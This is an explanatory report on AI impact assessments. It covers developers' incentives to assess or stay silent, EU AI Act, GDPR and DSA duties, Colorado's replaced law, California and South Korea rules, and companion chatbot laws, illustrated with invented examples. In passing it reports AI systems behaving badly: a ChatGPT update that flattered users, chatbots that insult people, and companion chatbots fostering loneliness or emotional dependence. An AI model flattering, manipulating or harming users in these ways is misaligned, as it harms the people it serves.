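### Why developers assess, and why they keep quiet

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people in autumn 2025: five at companies, two at non-profits, two at universities and one at a civil society group. They recruited the interviewees through their own contacts, and seven were in the United States, so the interviews are better for identifying motives than for measuring how common each one is. The interviewees were anonymous, which probably made them more candid. One company employee said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business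 metrics, or if regulation forces us".

The simplest reason to assess a product is to win customers. Suppose an assessment costs £100,000 and each business customer brings in £10,000 of profit a year. Ten extra customers would cover that cost within a year. A consumer app that makes £5 a year from each user would need 20,000 extra users, and few people choose a chatbot because of its impact assessment. This may be one reason companies that sell to businesses did so well in the transparency index. Certification bodies also use customers as a selling point. DNV's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* lists greater confidence from customers and regulators as a benefit. BDO notes that certification is less common among companies that use AI only internally, as one would expect if sales are the main motive.

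Concern for reputation affects which impacts developers assess. A chatbot that insults someone can produce an embarrassing screenshot within minutes. Low pay for a contractor's moderators is much less likely to embarrass the chatbot's developer. An academic interviewee said that companies focus on toxic content because it fits their usual way of managing risk. Concern for reputation can also discourage reporting. One company employee called the environment "a touchy subject" and said that firms report nothing rather than look bad. Another said that they downplayed bias in the current political climate.

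Outside scoring can change this a little. In 2024, when companies first submitted their own reports for the transparency index, they published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. But the effect depends on companies taking part, and half as many submitted reports the next year. One that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it didn't see itself as an AI developer. The 2025 index covered five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and all five ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one.

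Liability gives developers a reason to write less down. If a developer records that its companion chatbot may make some users lonelier and releases it anyway, a user who sues can use the record to argue that the company knew. Wan and colleagues think the risk of such lawsuits helps explain why companies publish less about risks than about capabilities. Copyright cases similarly discourage them from describing their training data. But ignorance is not a complete defence, because a court may ask why the company failed to look for an obvious danger. A well-advised developer might therefore do the assessment but publish very little of it. Reuel and colleagues suggest safe harbours, which are legal protections for those who report in good faith. These could help if they protect reporting without excusing the harm.

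Competition makes caution more expensive. Suppose two rival developers each expect a profit of £10 million from a new model, and a proper assessment costs £1 million. If both assess their models, each makes £9 million. If only one does, it launches later and loses another £3 million to its rival, so it makes £6 million and the rival makes £13 million. Each developer therefore earns £4 million more by skipping the assessment, whatever the other does. A company willing to give up £1 million to protect its users may not be willing to give up £4 million, especially if many of those users would switch to the unassessed product.

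Some gaps have more innocent causes. An interviewee at one company said that most social impacts have no good evaluation method and that designing one takes a very long time. Another said that emissions depend on where a data centre is, and that some cloud companies won't even reveal the postcode.

### The case for voluntary standards

Voluntary standards can exist long before a law does. IEEE published its 7010 standard in May 2020, two and a half years before ChatGPT came out. In July 2023, the first seven companies signed voluntary commitments with the White House, which they said they intended to keep until regulation covered the same issues. A developer acting alone can be even faster. OpenAI promised new checks soon after it released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users. Formal international standards are slower, and ISO/IEC 42005 appeared only in 2025.

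Developers and the researchers they work with also know a lot that legislators don't. When companion chatbots were new, nobody knew how to measure their effect on loneliness. If a law had required that measurement for each chatbot, companies would have reported unreliable numbers, and regulators would have had to take them seriously. OpenAI did something more useful by running a trial with outside researchers, which showed how difficult the measurement was.

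A voluntary standard can also be used across borders more easily than a law. A British employer can contractually require an Indian supplier to have ISO/IEC 42001 certification without waiting for either country's parliament to act. The supplier can show the same certificate to a buyer in Japan, which costs a small company much less than a different assessment for every country.

The best argument for voluntary assessment may be that it leaves developers free to experiment. Wang and colleagues observe that companies under voluntary schemes can try different approaches and aim at something other than minimising their legal risk. If one developer tests its chatbot with simulated users and another surveys real ones for six months, everyone can learn which method finds more problems. A law that prescribed one method too early could keep developers using a bad one. Experiments can also lead to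 better laws. According to Wan and colleagues, the first transparency index, from 2023, influenced the EU's transparency rules for general-purpose models.

This argument is strong where people are still working out how to measure an effect, provided that companies publish enough for others to learn from. It is much weaker for impacts that developers already know how to report. Several developers published detailed figures on their models' carbon emissions in 2022, but most of them have since stopped.

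## What does European Union law require before an AI system is used?

Several EU laws require impact assessments that can cover AI, and one product may need more than one assessment. Which laws apply depends on whether an organisation builds or uses the system, what the system is for and, for online services, how many people use them.

| Provision | Who assesses | What they assess | When it applies |
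|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 35 | Organisations whose use of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk | Risks to rights and freedoms | Since 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies and some companies that use high-risk systems | Harm to fundamental rights | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 9 | Developers of high-risk systems | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
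| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Systemic risks | Since 2 August 2025 |
| Digital Services Act, Article 34 | The largest online platforms and search engines | Systemic risks, including serious harm to well-being | After the Commission designates a service |

### Which deployers must assess effects on rights?

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, bans some systems and places its strictest requirements on the high-risk systems it allows. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, lists CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as high-risk examples. Some deployers must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use such a system. These rights are those in the EU Charter, including privacy, non-discrimination and social assistance.

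According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, an official copy of the provision, the duty to assess AI systems falls on public bodies and on private organisations that provide public services. It covers the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, except critical infrastructure such as the water supply. Any deployer, public or private, must also assess systems used to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

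Article 27 therefore doesn't apply to a private company that scores CVs, but it does apply to a public hospital that uses the same software to recruit nurses. A rejected applicant loses as much in either case. One defence of this distinction is that people can apply to another company but can't choose another benefits office, and many can't manage without a loan or insurance, though this defence fails if most employers in a city license the same software. A private employer will usually still need a data protection impact assessment, but it won't have to send a regulator an account of how the software affects applicants' rights.

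### A city that scores benefit claims

Suppose the city with 20,000 housing benefit claimants buys software that scores each claim for the risk of error or fraud. (All figures are invented.) The AI Act treats AI systems that evaluate people's eligibility for public benefits as high-risk. Because the city is also a public body, it has to describe six elements before it starts using the software.

| Element | What the city might write |
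|---|---|
| The process in which it will use the system | The software scores each claim from 0 to 100. An official examines every claim above 70 before stopping any payment. |
| How long and how often | Every working day for three years |
| Who is likely to be affected | 20,000 claimants and their families, including 300 claimants who speak little of the local language |
| Specific risks of harm | Wrongly stopped payments to about 40 people a year, 30 of them among those 300. Some could lose their homes. |
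| Human oversight | A trained official can overrule any score. |
| What happens if the harm occurs | The city restores payments within two days of a justified complaint, and stops using the scores after five wrongful stoppages in a month. |

The specific risks are the hardest element to describe. The city must take account of what the developer has disclosed about the software, but the developer doesn't know how quickly local landlords evict people. The city also has to decide which groups to check. In *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025) argue that AI can affect more than the 23 rights that the AI Act identifies, and they emphasise intersectionality, the way disadvantages combine. Suppose 2,000 of the city's claimants are disabled and 16 of them wrongly lose a payment. That rate is 0.8%, compared with 10% among people who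 speak little of the language. But if 60 people belong to both groups and 12 of them lose a payment, their rate is 20%, which the separate figures for each group would not show.

To find this out, the city needs to know who is disabled, which is sensitive personal data. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, lets deployers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias if that is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do. The city must keep the data secure and delete it after correcting the bias. The amendment doesn't require anyone to make this check.

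An assessment's entry on human oversight can easily make the oversight look better than it is. If the software flags 12 claims a day and the official has two hours to review them, each claim gets ten minutes. That may be too little time to phone a claimant through an interpreter, so a good assessment would include the official's workload.

After the assessment, the city sends the completed form to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. Article 27 doesn't require the city to wait for the regulator's approval before using the system. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can request the documentation through the regulator. The Act also requires public authorities to enter a summary of the findings in a largely public EU database. Outsiders can use this information to question the city, although the city may already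 be scoring claims by then.

The duty applies to the first use. The city must update its answers if it considers that any of the six elements has changed, for example because it starts scoring disability benefits too. It may rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case or on one by the developer, which could save small towns a lot of work. But a document that a supplier gives to fifty towns won't cover this city's 300 claimants or what happens to them when a payment stops.

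A larger gap is that the city never has to explain why it should use the software at all. It can complete all six elements truthfully, predict that some people will lose their homes, and go ahead unless another law prevents it. HUDERIA includes questions about whether a system should exist, but none of the six elements covers this.

### The overlap with data protection

The city also needs a data protection impact assessment, because it evaluates thousands of people automatically and the result can affect their income. Article 35 of the GDPR requires the city to describe how and why it uses their data, judge whether this is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people's rights and freedoms, and set out its safeguards. Where appropriate, it must also seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives.

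Article 27 does not include the older GDPR's necessity test, its duty to seek people's views, or its duty to consult the regulator when a high risk remains.

Article 27 originally provided only that the rights assessment "shall complement" the data protection assessment when the two overlapped, and did not specify how. Under the 2026 amendment, the city may refer to the relevant sections of its data protection assessment or copy them. It could sensibly reuse the list of claimant groups and the description of where the data comes from, but not the assessment's conclusions.

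The EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities, published a draft template for data protection assessments and took comments on it until 9 June 2026. Once it is final, the national authorities are to adopt it or make their own templates compatible with it. A city may then have to complete two standard forms for the same software, though cross-references between them should let it avoid repeating answers.

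### The Commission's draft template

On 16 November 2026, the European Commission published a draft of the form for Article 27. The Commission's AI Office, which helps to enforce the Act, developed the draft with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, according to *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The draft uses questions to guide deployers through the six elements in order. A draft explanatory notice covers which deployers need an assessment, when they need it, and how their duty relates to the developer's.

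The public can comment until 15 January 2027. The AI Office also invited deployers to try the form on one of their own systems, and took expressions of interest until 4 December 2026. If too many volunteer, it may select a balanced mix of uses, organisations and countries. The final form will be compulsory and also available as an online tool. Deployers will have at most ten and a half months between the end of the consultation and the start of the duty, and less if the Commission takes long to revise the draft.

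The questions matter because Article 27 doesn't explain how to judge whether a risk is serious. Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, has worked on this problem. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) sets out elements for a model template. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) is a guide for researchers with EU funding, which the Commission published with a warning that it is not official EU guidance.

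*Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the guide has assessors rate likelihood and severity on four levels, separately for each right, without numerical scores. They don't average across rights, so in the city's case a slight threat to data protection couldn't hide a severe threat to social assistance. The final template would benefit from a similar approach.

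However, a deployer can fill in a form without thinking hard about the answers. ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, welcomed the planned template, made ten recommendations for the assessments, and described its members as well placed to advise on them. They probably are, especially for a town with no human rights lawyer, but Article 27 doesn't require a deployer to consult them.

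### What the developer must do

Deployers can't assess a system properly unless its developer has done its own risk assessment. Under Article 9 of the AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from intended use and foreseeable misuse. It must reduce those risks, test the system against metrics chosen in advance, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must repeat these steps throughout the system's life.

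The developer of the benefits software might find, for example, that the software makes more errors on claims that people completed with an interpreter's help. The developer could retrain the model or change the form. If some of the problem remained, it would have to warn the city in the instructions, and the city could send all such claims to an official without scoring them. For most uses in Annex III, including this one, the developer checks its own compliance. The city also has good reason to run a pilot.

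General-purpose models have different rules, and the strictest apply to models with "systemic risk". Such risks come from a model's advanced capabilities and could spread widely, affecting public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations has systemic risk. Article 55 requires the developers of these models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

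A voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, sets out procedures for meeting these duties. Developers who sign its safety chapter must always examine four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They also look for other systemic risks, and the Code's examples include risks to public mental health, non-discrimination and the environment. A developer could therefore treat widespread emotional dependence as a systemic risk, but it has much more discretion here than with cyberattacks.

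The Code also requires developers to allocate four responsibilities for risk within the company: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses this requirement. For example, a product head might own the risk of harmful manipulation, a risk team monitor it, internal auditors check their work, and a board committee oversee them all. The Code requires developers to give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power.

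Following the Code helps show compliance but doesn't create the presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission had not yet requested such standards for general-purpose models. The AI Office nonetheless gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

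### Where well-being appears in the law

A recital in the AI Act's introduction gives AI the "ultimate aim of increasing human well-being". Recitals help courts interpret the law but create no duties by themselves. Article 27 doesn't mention well-being, and Article 9 covers health, safety and fundamental rights.

Some harms to well-being still count because they affect a right. The Charter protects people's mental as well as physical integrity, and gives children a right to the care necessary for their well-being. The city would therefore have to consider what an eviction does to a claimant's children, but would not have to measure whether claimants became less satisfied with their lives, as an assessor using IEEE 7010 might.

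The AI Act does not treat providing companionship to adults as a high-risk use, so Articles 9 and 27 normally do not apply to companion chatbots. The Act also bans harmful manipulation and the harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. These bans could cover a chatbot designed to pressure grieving users into paying, but almost certainly not one that is pleasant and honest but slightly bad for people's friendships.

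The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services, comes closest to imposing a duty to assess well-being. Article 34 applies to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated as very large. At least once a year, they must assess the systemic risks from their design and use. These include illegal content, harm to fundamental rights and elections, and "serious negative consequences to the person's physical and mental well-being". They must also assess the risks before introducing any function likely to have a critical impact on them. Other articles require them to reduce the risks they find and to pay for independent audits.

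These duties now apply to ChatGPT. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated it as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot on the list, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. OpenAI had until the end of November to comply. The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that these are only some of ChatGPT's users and that many questions about the designation remain open.

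An important question is how much of a ChatGPT conversation counts as search. Someone might look up the side effects of an antidepressant, then spend an hour telling ChatGPT how lonely they are. If OpenAI assessed only the lookup, it would miss the part most likely to affect the person's well-being. Assessing the whole conversation would make more sense, since the user sees one product and may not notice when it searches the web.

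If OpenAI wanted to give ChatGPT's search function a warmer voice, it would first have to decide whether the change was likely to have a critical impact, and Article 34 gives no numerical test. A slight fall in average satisfaction with friends would probably not be a "serious" consequence, but heavy emotional attachment might be, even if rare. If OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% held for the 159.1 million search users, about 240,000 people would show signs of such attachment. Article 34 doesn't require a trial with human users, so OpenAI could rely on simulated conversations, but an auditor could reasonably ask how it knew the simulations predicted effects on people.

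Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI would have to assess well-being under Article 34 only if the Commission found that they qualified as platforms or search engines and were large enough. An app with two million very lonely users might do more harm than a search engine with 50 million ordinary users, but the size threshold would exclude it.

The 2026 amendment makes the assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act the starting point for examining an AI system under the AI Act when the system is part of a very large platform or search engine, or qualifies as one itself. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

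### Why the high-risk duties start later

The same amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties for uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and public benefits, apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

The European Parliament's timeline says the amendment was adopted on 29 May 2026, but the Official Journal, the EU's legal record, gives later dates. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, and the Council, which represents national governments, approved it on 29 June. They signed the regulation on 8 July, and it was published in the Journal on 24 July, nine days before the original deadline.

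The delay happened mainly because the harmonised standards were not ready. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and the European standards bodies missed the first deadline in April 2025 and another that August. By October 2026 they had published one, on how developers manage quality, and were still working on the rest. National governments had also been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

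The European Parliament approved the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Supporters of the postponement argue that companies shouldn't have to comply before they can find out what compliance involves. Without a standard, a developer has to decide for itself how to test for bias, and it may have to repeat the work when the standard appears. Parliament's press release, *AI Act* (2026), gives the prevention of legal uncertainty as the reason for the postponement. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reports that banks, which will have to assess their credit scoring, also welcomed the extra time.

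Critics disagree about what the EU should have done instead. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment mostly postponed these demands without reducing them. Civil society groups, however, urged EU leaders in November to support full enforcement, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

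The case for delay is fairly strong for developers, since the missing standards were meant for them, but weaker for deployers. A city doesn't need a technical standard to write down whom its software affects, who checks the scores and how people can complain. It does benefit from the developer's risk information and a finished template, so some delay was reasonable. But the EU could have required a simple version of the assessment from August 2026 and added the rest later. At 40 wrongly stopped payments a year, about 53 people in the example city would lose a payment during the sixteen-month delay. An assessment wouldn't have protected all of them, but it might have led the city to arrange the interpreter and the two-day remedy sooner.

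For some products, the delay also extends beyond the new dates. If a developer lawfully sells the first copy of a system before the rules apply, it can keep selling the same design without meeting them until it changes the design significantly. A bank could therefore buy a credit-scoring system in 2029 that its developer never had to test under Article 9. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. Developers so have a reason to launch before December 2027 and then avoid major changes, including some that would make a system fairer.

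People outside the standards bodies may also find it hard to learn what the remaining standards will contain. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to develop them more transparently, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Her request matters for benefit claimants as well as companies because, if a standard sets a weak test for bias, a developer that passes it will still be presumed to comply, and the city will receive that developer's assurances as evidence for its own assessment.

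## What do laws elsewhere require, and why did Colorado withdraw its assessment duty?

The EU postponed its assessments of high-risk systems, and Colorado repealed a similar duty before it took effect. California still requires risk assessments for some automated decisions, and US federal agencies have to assess their own high-impact AI. South Korea only asks companies to make an effort to carry out assessments. Newer laws on companion chatbots come closest to regulating well-being, though the American ones deal with how a chatbot behaves and what its operator reports.

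### Colorado's 2024 act

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act in May 2024. It covered AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions about people's jobs, education, housing, loans, insurance, health care, legal services or government services. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact based on characteristics such as race, sex or disability.

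Deployers also had to complete an impact assessment for each system, repeat it every year and update it within 90 days of a substantial modification. They had to describe the system's purpose, benefits and data, analyse the risk of discrimination, and explain how they would reduce that risk and monitor the system. The state's attorney general could ask to see the assessment, but the act did not require deployers to publish it. Many deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt. A violation could cost up to $20,000.

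An employer using the CV-scoring software would therefore have had to look for gaps between men and women. Women take more career breaks than men, so this check might well have revealed the software's low scores for people with career breaks. But the assessment was much narrower than ISO's or UNESCO's. It centred on discrimination in decisions about people, so it would not have covered a companion chatbot that made its users lonelier.

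### Why Colorado replaced the act

When Polis signed the act, he wrote that he was concerned about its effect on the technology industry, and he expected legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. They failed to agree on a revision in their 2025 session and again in a special session that August, when they instead postponed the start to 30 June 2026.

In April 2026 xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued to stop the act. It argued that parts of the act violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and the federal Justice Department moved to join the case, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), an article by the privacy advocacy group EPIC. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. The attorney general, Phil Weiser, said he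 would not enforce the act that summer while its replacement was pending, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

Legislators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May. It passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on 14 May.

The lawsuit probably sped up the change, but it can't be the original reason, because the governor and the act's own sponsor had been trying to revise the act since 2024. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, traces the change to growing worries about overregulation. It mentions the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's decision to delay its own AI law. A bipartisan committee in Colorado then recommended the changes that legislators adopted.

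Business groups had complained that the act was vague and broad, and that it would burden small companies and drive others out of the state. One trade group, the Chamber of Progress, argued that it isn't always possible to tell what caused an AI system's discriminatory result or who was responsible. The group wanted the state to strengthen its existing civil rights laws instead. IBM and Microsoft were more favourable and asked mainly for narrower provisions.

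Polis said that replacing the act would boost innovation, and he called the new law "a model for the rest of the country" (The Center Square, *Colorado governor signs AI, jobs legislation*, 2026). Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told reporters that the first had been "pretty aggressive" and that he had perhaps been ahead of his time (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). EPIC, which had supported the 2024 act, objected that the new law removed its most important safety and testing requirements.

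The business case against the assessment duty is hard to judge because the act never applied, so nobody can show what its assessments would have cost or how much discrimination they would have revealed. The Chamber of Progress was right that causes are hard to identify, but an employer can find a gap in shortlisting rates without knowing the cause, and decide not to use the scores. The complaint about cost is stronger for a company with 60 employees than for a bank.

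### What the new law requires

From 1 January 2027, the new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, regulates "automated decision-making technology". The term covers software that uses personal data to produce a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output, if that output materially influences a decision in one of seven areas: education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential government services. An output materially influences a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

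Developers have to tell deployers what the software is for, what kinds of data they trained it on, its known limitations and risks, and how to monitor it and review its outputs. They also have to report material updates. Both developers and deployers have to keep records of their compliance for at least three years.

A deployer must tell people that it uses such software before the software influences a decision about them. A prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language what it decided and how the software contributed. The person can then ask for more information, correct factual errors in their data, and have a human reconsider the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained to reconsider such decisions and have the authority to change them, and must consider the relevant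 evidence rather than simply accept the software's output.

The law eliminates impact assessments, risk programmes and the duty of reasonable care, as another law firm, Morrison Foerster (2026), confirms. The closest remaining duty requires developers to disclose only the limitations and risks they already know about. A developer therefore has to tell its customers about a problem with how its software scores people with career breaks only if it has checked and found one.

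Suppose the employer with the CV software is in Colorado and relies on the scores without giving career breaks special treatment. If the pilot's shortlisting rates held for all 4,000 applicants, the employer would reject 2,920 of them, including about 80 people with career breaks whom recruiters would have interviewed. All 2,920 would get an explanation. If 2% asked for a human review, the reviewer would handle about 58 cases, and on average fewer than two would come from those 80 people. Each rejection might look reasonable on its own, and the pattern appears only when someone compares applicants who have career breaks with those who don't. An assessment would have made the employer do that comparison before it rejected those 80 people.

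Notices and reviews catch some errors that an assessment would miss. In an example from the state's draft rules, a landlord refuses to renew a tenant's lease because software counted violations of her rental agreement, although an investigation had cleared her of some of them. No test before launch could have found a mistake in one person's file, but she can find it herself if the landlord has to show her the data. A good law would require assessments as well as notices and reviews, since they deal with different kinds of error.

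Employers in Colorado that expect to be sued may still test their software, because existing discrimination law continues to apply. A court must divide the fault between the developer and the employer according to how much each contributed, and the new law generally voids contract clauses that would make the employer pay for the developer's share. But as with the developers who publish little about risks, an employer's lawyers may worry that testing would create a record a claimant could use.

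Enforcement looks weak. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before he acts, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need another 0.4 of a full-time employee, or about two days of work a week, to oversee automated decisions across much of the state's economy. The law also exempts many insurers and health-care organisations to varying degrees, although a hospital that uses the software to hire nurses is still covered. From January 2028 the attorney general must report each year how many actions he brought and how many chances to correct a violation he offered, so the public will be able to see how much enforcement there is.

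### The argument over Colorado's rules

The attorney general has to adopt detailed rules by the day the law takes effect. His department, the Colorado Department of Law, published a draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), in August 2026 and revised it in October. The August version would not let a company explain a rejection merely by citing its "internal standards or policies". If a score was one of the main reasons, the company would have to disclose it. A human review would have to finish within 45 days, without help from automated decision software. Where feasible, the reviewer would have to be someone other than the person who made the original decision or that person's subordinates.

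Even a careful review has limits under this draft. In one of its examples, a shop's software refuses a customer a credit card. The reviewer can stop after checking that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold. Nobody has to ask whether the threshold is fair, which is a question about the system's design and naturally belongs in an impact assessment.

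The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objects to several parts of the October version. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) writes that the rules presume software influenced a decision if the decision-maker looked at its output and made a decision consistent with it. The presumption would cover a recruiter who reads a CV carefully and reaches the same view as the software. Crenshaw is right that agreement doesn't prove influence. But the draft lets the employer rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review, and only the employer knows how its recruiters work, so asking it for that evidence seems fair.

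The Chamber's complaint about time is stronger. Final rules may appear only shortly before companies have to follow them, and the attorney general has said only that he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw asks for at least twelve months after publication and an analysis of what the rules will cost. Technology and banking groups also complained about the timetable, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Consumer groups had the opposite concern at the October hearing, where EPIC warned that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility for harm.

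### California's risk assessments

California requires assessments of the kind Colorado dropped, but as part of its privacy law. Its regulations took effect on 1 January 2026 and require a business to assess certain risky uses of personal data. These include selling the data, using it to train some kinds of AI, and using automated technology to make a significant decision about someone's finances, housing, education, job or health care.

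The duty applies only to businesses that California's privacy law covers. A business is covered if it has annual revenue of roughly $28 million or more, handles personal data on at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns more than half of its revenue from selling or sharing such data (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Colorado's new law has no size threshold and also applies to non-profits.

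California's definition of automated technology is also narrower, covering only technology that substantially replaces human decision-making. If a recruiter knows how to interpret the CV score, considers it alongside other relevant information and has the authority to decide differently, the software falls outside the definition. The employer then needs no assessment for using the software, though it might need one for another reason, such as using sensitive data. This gives employers a good reason to involve a human, but also a reason to exaggerate what the human does, since a recruiter who has 30 seconds for each CV may meet these three conditions on paper.

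A business required to do the assessment must state its specific purpose, the data it will use, how long it will keep the data and roughly how many people are involved. For automated decisions, it must also describe the system's logic, assumptions and limitations, and how it will use the output. It must set out the benefits, the negative impacts on people's privacy and its safeguards. The regulations use a broad sense of privacy, and their examples of negative impacts include discrimination, lost income and psychological harm such as anxiety. An assessor could record that constant scoring makes employees anxious, but the regulations don't require the business to check this with a questionnaire like the WHO-5.

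The business must finish the assessment before it starts the activity, and someone with a say in whether to go ahead must review and approve it. The stated goal is to restrict or prohibit the use of the data if the risks to privacy outweigh the benefits. This is closer to a test of whether a system should exist than anything in Article 27 of the EU's AI Act. But the business weighs the benefits and risks itself, and the benefits can include its own profit.

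For activities that began before 2026 and are still going on, the deadline is 31 December 2027. A business must review each assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change.

The regulator sees little of these assessments unless it asks. By 1 April 2028, businesses must tell the California Privacy Protection Agency how many assessments they did in 2026 and 2027 and what kinds of data these covered, and an executive must attest to the information under penalty of perjury. The agency or the state's attorney general can also demand a full assessment, which the business must provide within 30 days. Rejected applicants have no right to see it, and the business doesn't have to publish it, whereas Canada's directive requires federal departments to publish theirs.

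California also has separate rules on automated decisions, which apply from 1 January 2027. A business must tell people in advance about the technology and usually let them opt out or appeal to a human. Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for software that an employer uses solely to assess an applicant's ability to do the job, if it works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. An employer needs evidence on both points to rely on this exception, so the exception may encourage more testing than the assessment does.

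### US federal agencies and South Korea

The Trump administration opposed Colorado's 2024 act but requires its own agencies to carry out impact assessments. The requirement comes from M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, and applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A system that decides who gets disability benefits would normally qualify. A government can consistently hold itself to rules it would not impose on companies, but the requirement suggests that the administration sees some value in impact assessments.

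Before using such a system, an agency must test it and complete an assessment covering its purpose and expected benefits, the quality of its data, its effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs, and a plan for reassessment. A reviewer in the agency who did not work on the system must examine it, and an official must formally accept the remaining risk. Agencies must also monitor the system, train the staff who use it, seek public feedback and offer a way to appeal. They had until April 2026 to make existing systems comply or stop using them.

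An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements for a particular system, and small pilots can be exempt. Exempting pilots is reasonable while an agency is learning whether a tool works, but a pilot can still deny someone benefits. The memorandum does not cover national security systems or private companies' use of AI on their own customers and employees.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers high-impact AI in areas such as health care, hiring, lending and public services. Companies that provide it must manage risks, ensure human oversight, protect users and keep records of these measures. The act's wording on impact assessments is weaker. Companies should "make efforts" to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before offering the product, so a company that skips the assessment breaks no firm rule.

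The act does give companies an incentive to have their products assessed, because government bodies that buy high-impact AI must give priority to products that have been through an assessment. That could matter a great deal to a company selling benefits software to government, but hardly at all to one selling hiring software to private employers. The South Korean government promised not to impose fines under the act for at least its first year. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which a large developer could pay more easily than it could run a four-week trial with human users.

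### Laws on companion chatbots

None of these laws would normally require a company to assess whether an adult becomes lonelier after months of using a chatbot. Legislators have addressed that kind of harm mostly after reports of young people in crisis. California passed its companion chatbot law, SB 243, in October 2025, and Colorado followed with HB 26-1263 in May 2026. China's internet regulator first published its rules on human-like services as a draft in December 2025.

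| Law | Main rules for the chatbot | Reporting | Assessment before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | A protocol for users who mention suicide. For known minors, a reminder every three hours to take a break, and measures against sexual images | Yearly figures on crisis referrals, from July 2027 | No |
| Colorado, HB 26-1263 | A suicide protocol and age estimation. For minors, no rewards for heavier use, and measures against sexual content and simulated emotional dependence | A yearly public report, from July 2027 | No |
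| China, December 2025 draft | A reminder after two hours of continuous use, steps to detect dependence, and a human who takes over if a user threatens suicide | An assessment report to the regulator | Yes, at launch and after major changes |

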